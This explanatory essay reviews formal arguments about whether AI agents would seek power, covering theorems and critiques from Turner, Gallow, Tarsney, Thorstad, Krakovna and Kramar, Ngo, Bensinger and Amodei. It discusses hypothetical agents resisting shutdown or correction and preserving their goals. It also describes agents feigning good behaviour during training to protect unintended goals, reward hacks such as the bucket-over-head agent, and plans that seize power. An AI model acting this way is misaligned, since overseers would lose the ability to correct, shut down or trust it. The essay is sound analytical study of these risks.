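Turner and Tadepalli also apply their theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids deadly traps. At the start, the agent can press up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose it dies unless it presses down. If its goal is about which button to press, four times as many relabelled goals favour one of the other buttons as favour down, so most of these agents die. Most goals about where the agent ends up later in the game, however, favour staying alive, because the agent can reach many more outcomes if it survives the first move.

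The two counts give opposite predictions about the same situation, so a forecaster has to know what an agent's goals are about before counting them. Turner and Tadepalli think agents are less worrying, but also less useful, if they are retargetable only over actions.

They then ask whether an agent would leave the first room. An agent that leaves can reach far more different screens after 1,000 steps than one that stays, because it can see more rooms and carry more combinations of items. Most reward functions over the final screen therefore favour leaving. But the agent must also be able to learn to leave. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for collecting items will make it leave. A better algorithm that can find the sword a few rooms away may leave if the sword gives more reward than the key in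 the first room.

They speculate from this that more capable training methods are usually more retargetable, because a useful method can train agents for many different tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function. The first step is convincing, since a method that can train an agent only to sweep floors isn't very useful. But the conclusion counts all settings equally, and developers who can retarget an agent towards power can presumably also retarget it away from power, if they can tell which settings do that.

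### Turner's later cautions

Turner originally drew strong conclusions from this work. In his doctoral thesis, submitted in June 2022, he wrote that since most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" (Turner, 2022). Turner and Tadepalli were more careful in a footnote to their paper, where they cautioned that they use "reward function" loosely, because training an agent on a reward doesn't ensure that it will try to maximise that reward in new situations.

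Two years later, Turner (2024) went much further in the essay *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong*. He said that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because he had believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. He now describes reward as a tool that controls how strongly each training example changes the neural network. The trained network may pursue something other than reward or have no long-term goal at all. If so, a theorem about the best policy for a given reward function may reveal little about a system trained with that reward.

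The essay also argues that counting the possible functions with some property doesn't show that training will probably produce one of them. Turner raises this objection against the argument that AI systems will secretly scheme against their developers. He notes that by the same reasoning, neural networks should just memorise their training data, which they don't. The objection applies equally to inferring from "two thirds of reward functions favour survival" that two thirds of trained agents will try to survive.

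Some readers disagreed strongly. One replied that people design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, even if the algorithms don't fully succeed. This reader argued that if an agent would be dangerous after perfect training, flaws in the training would be very unlikely to make it safe. That is a good reason not to count on such flaws. But the argument is about the reward function the developers chose, so it doesn't support a prediction based on counting all possible reward functions.

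Turner still worried about people building AI systems into agents and telling them to carry out large-scale projects. When a reader asked about training an AI for a very long time to achieve specific outcomes in many different environments, he agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", because it might produce an agent with broad goals.

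## What can be predicted about an agent with a randomly drawn goal

Turner's theorems describe agents that collect a reward at every step, but an agent may instead care about the final outcome or about its whole history. Gallow and Tarsney both drop the step-by-step rewards and ask what an observer could predict about an agent that maximises expected utility without knowing anything about its goal. Both find a little truth in the convergence thesis, but Gallow still thinks it is mostly false, while Tarsney aims to defend part of it.

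### Drawing desires at random

In Gallow's model, Sia's desires are a function *D* that assigns a number to every "world", a complete history of everything that happens. A world includes what Sia does and how long she survives, so she can care about those things for their own sake. Gallow explained that her desires can be satisfied even in worlds where she dies early or never exists.

He draws the numbers at random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected value, μ. Each number is as likely to be a given distance above μ as below it. The observer can infer nothing about how much Sia values one world from how much she values another.

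Her expected utility for an act *A* is then

$$\mathbb{E}_A[D] = \sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world *W* if she does *A*. Suppose she has to choose once between two acts, such as building a factory and doing nothing. Gallow proves that she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are and whatever she believes about their consequences.

Each possible set of desires has a mirror image, in which a world that was 3 above average is 3 below. The two sets are equally likely, so Sia is as likely to want to prevent a milk delivery as to want to make one. If she prefers the factory with the original desires, she prefers doing nothing with the mirrored ones, so the two preferences must be equally common.

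Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* acts. This is a low bar, since an 11% chance is enough when there are ten acts. When Sia has only two acts to choose from and no later choices, neither act is convergent.

### Leaving less to chance

With three or more acts, the odds can be uneven. Suppose Sia can bring about one known world, toss a coin to decide between two others, or roll a die to decide between six more. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers to her, which tends to lie closer to μ than a single number does. The die roll is worth the average of six, which tends to lie closer still. The known world is therefore the most likely to be far above μ and also the most likely to be far below it.

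If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

and Sia becomes more likely to choose an act as this quantity rises. The formula gives the following odds for the three acts.

| Act | Relative spread | Chance that Sia likes it best |
|---|---|---|
| Known world | 1 | 39% |
| Coin toss | 0.71 | 33% |
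| Die roll | 0.41 | 28% |

Gallow's own illustration, with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, gives 38%, 33% and 29%.

He also proves that Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. An act comes close to this minimum if it leaves almost everything to chance while the alternatives leave almost nothing. Its expected utility is then very near μ, so Sia chooses it only if the other *n* − 1 acts all fall below μ, which each does half the time.

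The minimum applies only to what Gallow calls grand-world decisions, in which each act leads to different worlds. If Sia cared only about which prize she received and could pick any prize, she would never strictly prefer a random one. But if she can also care about how she gets the prize, she might prefer a random one because she enjoys the surprise.

Gallow sees no reason to think that a bias towards predictable acts favours the items on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is smarter, so improving her mind may leave more to chance than not improving it. If she is a disruptive agent, staying alive may also leave more to chance than dying. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded. Gallow adds that Sia can be biased towards an act and still be unlikely to choose it. Similarly,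 people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

Several readers of the draft objected to the condition that Sia's desires for different worlds are unrelated, because similar worlds should matter to her in similar ways. An agent that wants milk delivered, for example, doesn't mind which of a thousand routes the van takes. The bias is much weaker if desires are related in this way. Suppose an act could lead to any of 1,000 equally likely worlds. Under Gallow's assumptions, the spread of its expected utility is only 3% of the spread for a known world. If Sia's desires for those worlds instead have a correlation of 0.99, the figure is more than 99%, and the bias against the act almost disappears. The result about two acts still holds, because the mirror argument also works for related desires.

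### Choices that lead to more choices

Sia usually has to make a series of choices. In one of Gallow's examples, she is offered a different prize each day and can either take it or wait, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she has to take one, each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day.

A reader of Gallow's draft used the difference between plans and first moves to criticise his interpretation of his result about two acts. In the prize game, Sia is as likely to prefer "take the first prize" to "wait and take the fifth" as the reverse, and the same is true of any other two plans. But nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. The convergence thesis is about whether agents with many different goals share a first move, and comparing two complete plans can't show whether they do. The reader's point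 seems right, and the prize game shows that it applies to Gallow's own model.

The example also depends on waiting not being bad in itself. With random desires, Sia is as likely to enjoy a delay as to mind it, but on the milk errand, every delay is a loss.

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want to do later and makes the best choice given that prediction. Gallow finds that both are biased towards having more choices later, though he warns that the bias may not be equally strong in each.

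The same reasoning supports goal preservation, one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change her desires so that she is sure to pick *a*. If she cares only about which one she gets, changing her desires never helps, and it hurts if she prefers *b*. If she also cares about whether her desires change, she compares three worlds: keeping them and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. She keeps her desires in two of the three, so if she is equally likely to value each world most, she keeps them two thirds of the time.

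Gallow thinks this carries over to many other decisions, but not to all. In one exception, Sia has two buttons. Pressing the left one makes her want only to press the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left one as often as possible. If she wants to press the left button as often as possible, she should press it even though this changes her desires. Her new desire will lead her to press the right button, which will make her want to press the left one again.

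The option that leads to more choices can also be the more dangerous one. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, the chance that she plays is ten in eleven.

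This shows that an option can offer more choices without favoring survival, but the example relies heavily on Sia's desires being unrelated. She has to value being alive after one round quite differently from being alive after two. If she cared only about whether she ended up alive, she would play only if she preferred to be dead.

Gallow told readers that a bias towards more choices may amount to a bias towards survival and resources in some decisions, but that it favours self-destruction in many others. He also suggested that futures without humans might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. His conclusion that neither survival nor resources is convergent therefore means that random desires alone don't produce a bias towards them in every decision. It doesn't rule out such a bias in the many real environments where resources reliably lead to more choices.

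### Can giving up a goal be rational?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge even the case for preserving goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by abandoning a goal.

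In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She spends that day painting and doesn't press the button, so she pursues the goal while she has it. By the second day she no longer has the goal, so when she stops painting, she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has.

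One reply is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it. The *Timing Problem* paper answers that abandoning a goal can't count as failing at it while the agent still has the goal. The failure comes later, when the agent no longer has it. A critic who wrote up the Marian example responded that an agent can violate means-rationality before failing at its goal, because means-rationality requires taking the necessary means to one's goal, and keeping the goal is one of them.

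The critic's reply is convincing for an agent that maximises expected utility, because such an agent judges the future by the goal it has now. If a blue wall is worth 1 to Marian and any other wall is worth 0, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0. Omohundro expected the chess robot to protect its goal for the same reason. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the argument as it applies to any agent that cares only about maximising its utility function.

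Another reader of the paper put the difference in symbols. Let $V_t$ be the agent's goal at time *t* and $s_t$ the state of the world. The agent might maximise either

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big].$$

An agent that maximises the sum on the left judges every later state by its original goal, so it protects that goal. An agent that maximises the sum on the right judges each state by whatever goal it has by then, so it wouldn't protect its current goal and would want to swap it immediately for a very easy one. Southan denied that the paper assumes this second kind of agent, and said the paper doesn't predict what any agent will do.

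He also accepted that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI system might well preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. His objection is therefore to the claim that rationality alone requires every agent to preserve its goals. It gives little reason to expect an agent with a two-day job to forget the job overnight.

### Power as a set of lotteries

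Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree that branches at choices and chance events. Each path through the tree ends in one of a fixed number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

He assumes less than Gallow about how the agent's utilities arise. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't make a utility function more or less likely, that no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. The utilities don't have to be unrelated to each other or symmetric around an average.

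Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A random agent might be at least as likely to choose more power as less, be strictly more likely to choose more, or choose more with probability 1. The result depends on what "a wider range of lotteries" means, and he considers four definitions.

| Definition | Option A gives more power than option B if… | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
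| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A also lets the agent shift each of B's lotteries slightly in any direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers B's lotteries and others, once some outcomes swap labels | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | A meets the interiority condition, once some outcomes swap labels | Is more likely to choose A |

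Suppose three candidates each have a 1/3 chance of winning an election. An agent that can raise the first candidate's chance to 1/2, and lower the other two to 1/4 each, has more power by the inclusion definition than one that can't affect the result. The extra power is useful only if the agent prefers the first candidate to the average of the other two. Otherwise, it can leave the election alone and lose nothing.

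An agent that can do this for any of the three candidates has more power by the interiority definition, and it gains from this unless it is indifferent among all three. If it values the candidates at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

Relabelling makes it possible to compare options that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the results. In Tarsney's counterexample for permuted inclusion, one option is a lottery over three outcomes with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the first two outcomes swap labels, the second option includes the first and adds another lottery. But the third outcome always has a chance of 1/6, so only the agent's preference between the first two matters. The agent takes the first option if it prefers the first outcome and the second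 option if it prefers the second. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to take the second option than the first.

His example for permuted interiority compares a choice between two known outcomes with a coin toss between two others. Some agents will prefer the coin toss because they like both of its outcomes better. But if an agent values all four outcomes differently, the choice is better in at least three and at most five of the six ways to divide the outcomes between the choice and the coin toss.

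Gallow's birthday-candle remark suggests that results like these are too trivial to matter. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents will make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. For example, the voter with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 should accept up to a 20% risk of causing the worst candidate to win in order to be able to help any candidate it likes.

Tarsney also thinks they support some of the items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If a living agent can get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as death. Free information never takes a lottery away, which is the idea behind Good's theorem. Money, energy and computing power come close to satisfying interiority if they help with every goal, though he says this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

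He concedes that real options will rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most choices rule out something that another choice would have allowed. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, but one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If a group of friends are ordering a pizza and all of them would go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings.

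### Why no ranking of power is complete

The four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair and still predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

In the four-outcome version of the proof, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the other three at 0.

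| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out an outcome | Expected utility of raising an outcome's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent chooses to rule out the bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent chooses to raise the chance of the good one. Swapping the outcomes' labels doesn't turn one kind of agent into the other, so Tarsney's assumptions allow nearly all random agents to be easily pleased, or nearly all to be hard to please. Any ranking that puts one option first therefore gives the wrong prediction for one of these populations. Ranking the options equally is wrong for both, because neither population is evenly split.

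Tarsney considers measuring power by finding the highest probability the agent could give each possible set of outcomes, then averaging those probabilities. This measure fits the everyday idea of power fairly well. In the example, it gives both options a score of about 0.65, so it can't be used to predict what either kind of agent will do.

An observer who knows even a little about the goal can make better predictions. A machine that has to prove a theorem resembles the hard-to-please agent, since most possible outcomes don't include a proof. It will want the power to make one unlikely outcome more likely. A machine that only has to prevent a reactor meltdown resembles the easily pleased agent and will want the power to prevent a few disasters. Both goals are specific, but they call for different kinds of power. Tarsney expects such differences to matter less for agents that could gain near-absolute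 power.

### Where the two accounts differ

Gallow and Tarsney agree that an agent with a randomly drawn goal tends to favor options that leave it more choices, if the options are otherwise alike. In the prize game, Tarsney's assumptions also imply a 90% chance that the agent waits on the first day, as long as no two prizes are equally good.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival partly because they describe death differently. Suppose an agent can either die, or live and then choose between doing nothing and two other activities. If dying leads to the same outcome as doing nothing, as Tarsney suggests, no agent strictly prefers to die. Two thirds of random agents strictly prefer to live, because they like one of the other activities best, and the rest are indifferent. If dying is a separate outcome that the agent may value for its own sake, as in Gallow's model, a quarter of random agents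 prefer to die and three quarters prefer to live.

Tarsney recognises that agents may also care about their own actions, and that some may be averse to seeking power. He grants that no kind of power would then attract every agent. But if the observer knows nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so he thinks random agents might still choose more power more often than not.

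Gallow and Tarsney also make different assumptions about the shape of the agent's desires. Gallow's assumptions make easily pleased and hard-to-please agents equally common, because his mirror images turn one kind into the other. In the example with four outcomes, ruling one out is better exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest do. Mirroring the utilities reverses that inequality, so a random agent has a 50% chance of choosing each option. Unlike Tarsney's assumptions, Gallow's give definite odds, but only because they fix how common each kind of agent is.

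Tarsney and Gallow disagree about thinking harder for a similar reason. Tarsney counts any gain in information as a gain in power, whereas Gallow's random desires make Sia slightly less likely to improve her mind if she can't predict what she would do afterwards. That unpredictability doesn't matter to an agent that wants the wall blue and doesn't care how it gets that way, because it only needs to know that its smarter self will get the wall blue.

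## From most possible goals to the goals an AI system is trained to have

Developers choose an AI system's tasks and rewards, watch how it behaves and try to correct what they don't like, so its goals aren't drawn at random. Even if staying on and keeping options open would serve most possible goals, it takes a further argument to show that a particular system will have one of those goals. Turner and colleagues left this to future work, which they expected to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

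### The old lady and the robber

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by counting relabelled goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. But he acts on the values he has, so the swap doesn't help predict what he will do.

The swap might still matter if Thorstad could easily have ended up with the other values. He thinks this is the most natural way to read the theorems. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown was lucky, because most rearrangements of its values would have made it resist. Thorstad denies that his own decency is lucky in this way. Suppose he could also blackmail the lady (−150) or murder her (−500). The four values can then be assigned in 24 ways, and 18 of these favour a crime, whereas one of the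 two did before. But having more crimes available hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

Suppose, for example, that developers succeed 98% of the time in giving an agent a goal that lets people shut it down, and that its goal is random whenever they fail. If 90% of random goals favour resisting shutdown, the agent has a 1.8% chance of resisting. If it had vastly more options and 99.9% of random goals favoured resisting, the chance would still be just under 2%. The chance of resistance therefore depends mostly on how often developers fail, which the theorems don't estimate. In an earlier version of his argument, Thorstad accepts that choosing the right reward function may be hard but says that this has to be argued for, not assumed.

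Developers do fail to give systems the goals they intend, though they don't usually train bad goals in place of good ones. Thorstad himself describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. He replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is good evidence that the model knew what people would object to, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it were running a laboratory under time pressure.

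Ngo and colleagues argue that training might favour goals that lead to power-seeking. An agent with a large, long-term goal that its developers didn't intend may realise that they will penalise bad behaviour, and so behave well during training. This earns it high reward, which reinforces the goal that made it behave well. Such goals could therefore become common even if they are rare at first. But the mechanism requires an agent that already cares about what happens after training, because an agent that wants only to finish its current task has no reason to behave well now for the sake of later opportunities.

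In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith concedes that it may not be very hard to train capable systems not to seek power in unintended ways. Humans may seek power because evolution often rewarded it, whereas developers would try to prevent it. He still expects the incentive to seek power to arise by default in systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives.

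### Dreamland

Thorstad's other objection replaces the shutdown state in the two-room environment with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions.

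If Dreamland has 100 states and each state's reward is an independent random number, a very patient agent should choose Dreamland for about 97% of goals. With the single shutdown state in place of Dreamland, the figure was 24%.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive choices. They can accept the result, but then designers can easily make agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. If it gave all 100 the same reward, the figure would fall back to 24%. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this answer, but it means that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, so the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't determine much either.

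Defenders can reply that we should count only the differences that agents' goals are likely to be about. Turner and Tadepalli found that this choice matters in Montezuma's Revenge, where goals about buttons and goals about later screens gave opposite predictions. People train agents to deliver milk, write software and make money, and none of that happens in Dreamland. An agent with one of these goals would ignore Dreamland, however many different outcomes were possible there.

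That seems like a good answer to Dreamland, but it changes the argument. The forecast now depends on knowing what people train agents to do, and someone who knows that may also know that an agent's goal is easy, urgent or soon finished.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the theory to trained agents. They start from the fact that training can't test an agent in every situation. For example, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game that rewards reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the end of the level. Training therefore rewarded "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" equally. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

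Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions during training were the best available. These reward functions can assign any value to states that never came up in training. They then imagine the agent arriving in a new state, where it can either shut down or continue into other new states.

Some of these are states that the agent can keep returning to. Let $V_s$ be the expected number of visits to such a state *s*, with later visits discounted:

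$$V_s = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s)\Big].$$

The agent collects the reward for *s* on every visit, but it collects the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose shutdown is nevertheless the best choice under some goal. Then

$$r_{\text{off}} \ge r_s V_s.$$

If $V_s$ is greater than 1, shutdown must have a higher reward than *s*. Swapping the two rewards gives a new goal, under which the agent can get $r_{\text{off}}V_s$ by returning to *s* repeatedly but only $r_s$ by shutting down, so it should stay on. The new goal still fits the training data, because neither state came up in training.

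If there are *n* states like *s*, each one gives a different swap, so staying on is better than shutting down for at least *n* times as many goals as the reverse. That is at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the total, or 90% with nine such states. A state that the agent reaches after ten steps and can return to every ten steps meets the condition if γ is above about 0.93. Any state that the agent can keep revisiting meets it if γ is close enough to 1.

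Turner and colleagues' shutdown state, by contrast, keeps giving its reward forever. This makes a large difference, as a small example shows. Suppose the agent can shut down or go to one of three other states and stay there, and the rewards of the four states are 10, 5, 2 and 0, in any order. The table shows in how many of the 24 possible assignments the agent should stay on, first with these rewards and then with 11 subtracted from each, which makes them all negative.

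| Rewards | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2 and 0 | 18 | 24 |
| −1, −6, −9 and −11 | 18 | 0 |

With the original rewards, a patient agent should never shut down, because even the second-best reward adds up to far more than 10 if it keeps coming. With the lower rewards, a patient agent should always shut down, because otherwise it would keep receiving negative rewards. Krakovna and Kramar rule out the second case by assuming that no reward is negative. Much of their result comes from that assumption and the decision to count shutdown only once.

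### What a narrow task does to the assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for research on how likely these are to hold. Most of them could fail for a narrow task such as fetching coffee.

| Assumption | How a coffee errand might break it |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | It may learn only a routine for fetching coffee |
| Training picks at random among the goals that fit | Training may favour a simple goal, such as having the coffee delivered |
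| No reward is negative | Each minute of delay may cost something |
| The discount factor is high | The customer may want the coffee now |
| The agent can't get back to any state it saw in training | It may return to a familiar kitchen, or developers may have switched it off after every practice run |
| There are finitely many states and actions | The errand makes little difference here |

The assumption about familiar states requires shutdown to be new to the agent, so it fails if developers switch the agent off after each practice run. If shutdown came up in training, swapping its reward could change how well the goal fits the training data.

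The proof also fails for a robot that has delivered its coffee if shutdown and every other remaining state are worth 0 to it, because swapping their rewards then changes nothing.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the goal is chosen at random. Krakovna and Kramar first describe a goal in terms of a situation's features, but then simplify it to a separate reward for each state. If training drew those rewards at random, an agent in an unfamiliar CoinRun level would do something arbitrary. The actual agent ran to the end of the level, as it had in training. It had learned the wrong goal, but a simple one that applied to new levels as well as old ones. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that training can leave a goal ambiguous, but also evidence against treating all the remaining goals as equally likely.

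The theorem fits better if an agent has to pursue some open-ended project for years in conditions unlike its training. Even then, as Thorstad notes, the theorem's conclusion is that the agent will avoid shutdown, not that it will seek power over people. An agent could avoid shutdown without acquiring anything.

### Ngo and Turner on what agents learn

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Turner on a more basic question in an online discussion of Turner's work. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. One of his reasons was that practical reward functions are simple, in that they usually let an agent gain reward repeatedly, by the same means in many situations, so the agent benefits from staying safe and continuing to gain it.

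Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. If developers took a highly intelligent planner that had no goals yet and trained it on a random reward function, it probably would acquire such instrumental goals. But developers start with a neural network that can't do anything. If they trained that on a random reward function, it would probably get stuck early and never form the concept of a goal. Developers also choose the rewards throughout training, and Ngo thought they might produce intelligent agents that lack whatever it takes to be ambitious on a large scale.

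He also argued that the goals agents learn could be very different from their reward functions. He gave a hypothetical in which it is easy to train neural networks to follow rules but very hard to train them to plan for outcomes. In that case, agents trained on almost any reward function would do well without developing convergent instrumental goals.

Turner defended optimal behaviour as a simplified first step. Ngo answered that optimal behaviour in the real world isn't a simplified version of intelligence, because it would take infinite computing power and would resemble a cheat sheet more than a skill. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

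Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had been "a serious error". He still thought the theorems revealed something interesting about agents that plan using an internal utility function. One of his other arguments also still holds. An agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that it can't finish a job after someone switches it off, since people notice this easily. But the argument applies only to an agent that chooses its actions by working out what will get the job done. If training has taught an agent how to fetch coffee and nothing more, it will fetch the coffee without ever comparing that with seizing power.

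### When most plans that work are dangerous

Some researchers think the danger doesn't depend on the agent's goals. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines a plan picked at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

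- The task is so hard that success usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats.
- People are potential threats, and their bodies and everything they need to live are resources.

He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself". He doesn't claim that every successful plan is deadly, only the vast majority.

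In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner points out that this isn't really instrumental convergence, because the claim is about most plans that achieve one hard goal, not about most goals. He calls it success-conditioned convergence. It is more directly relevant than the theorems to an agent with a concrete goal, because the goal can be as specific as anyone likes, as long as it is hard to achieve.

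The argument gives very different results for hard and easy tasks. Suppose each extra bit needed to write a plan down halves its weight, and that adding a takeover to a plan takes 20 more bits. Among plans that succeed, the odds of drawing the one with the takeover instead of the direct one are

$$2^{-20}\times\frac{p_1}{p_0},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances that the direct plan and the takeover plan succeed. If the task is delivering milk and the takeover raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99, the odds are about one in a million. If the task is so hard that the direct plan has a one-in-a-billion chance and the takeover plan has an even chance, they are nearly 500 to 1 in favour of the takeover. The ratio of $p_1$ to $p_0$ also decided how long an agent should prepare before starting its task, so two quite different arguments agree that difficulty matters far more than how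 specific the goal is.

Turner's main objection is that nobody can say what most successful plans are like without first deciding how likely each plan is. Weighting plans by length is one way to do this, and it assumes something about how an AI chooses. He compares the world to a hallway with a one-way door to a room of apples at one end and a one-way door to a room of bananas at the other. The doors prevent anyone from having both fruits, but they don't determine which fruit a person will pick. Similarly, the world determines what Turner calls the alignment tax, which is how much less likely the best safe plan is to succeed than the best plan overall, but whether an AI will accept that lower chance of success to stay safe depends on the AI.

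For example, suppose that among the plans that would work, 1,000 are dangerous for every one that is safe. An AI that picked among them at random would choose a dangerous plan 99.9% of the time. If its training made it 10,000 times as likely to choose any given safe plan as any given dangerous one, it would choose a dangerous plan only about 9% of the time. That is still alarming if the dangerous plans would kill everyone, but it is far below 99.9%, even though the mix of plans is the same.

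A reader of Turner's essay thought this was too hasty. The reader imagined two containers of gas connected by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door won't trap nearly all the gas on one side, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the molecules have nearly all of them on one side. A device that tracked the molecules and opened and shut the door at the right moments could in principle trap the gas that way, but the explanation is still good. Likewise, the reader said, if most programs that would produce a brain emulation would also kill everyone, saying that some AI could in principle choose differently is a weak reply. Turner answered that the problem would still lie in how people generate the programs, not in the space of programs itself. The reader didn't claim to know whether AI is like the gas.

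The analogy depends on nobody sorting the molecules, whereas developers deliberately use training to sort plans. It is much less clear that training can sort them finely enough for a task nobody has done before. Bensinger argues separately that it can't. He thinks current methods produce systems whose plans are, in the ways that matter, more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He doesn't think imitating people would change this, since a system can predict people without resembling them, just as it can predict clouds without being a cloud. Most of his case therefore rests on a position about how AI systems choose. Turner leaves open a weaker version of the argument, in which training hard for success tends to produce systems that choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many dangerous plans.

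### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticises the argument that training will teach AI models to seek power. According to this argument, developers train a model on many tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general, and then does so in the real world. Amodei thinks that people who treat this as proof are overrating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives". In his experience, it is very hard to predict from first principles what a model will learn from millions of training environments.

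He says the argument assumes, without stating it, that a model has one narrow goal and acts only to achieve it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated. A model first learns from a huge amount of human writing, which gives it a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas". Later training mostly selects among these rather than creating a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone.

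Amodei is still worried, but for different reasons. Models behave in many strange ways, and some of that behaviour will be persistent and coherent, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate stories about AI rebellions, or decide that humans deserve to die because of how they treat animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than any goal the mastermind pursues. Giving such a model a small, easy task would offer little protection, because it wouldn't be seeking power to complete the task.

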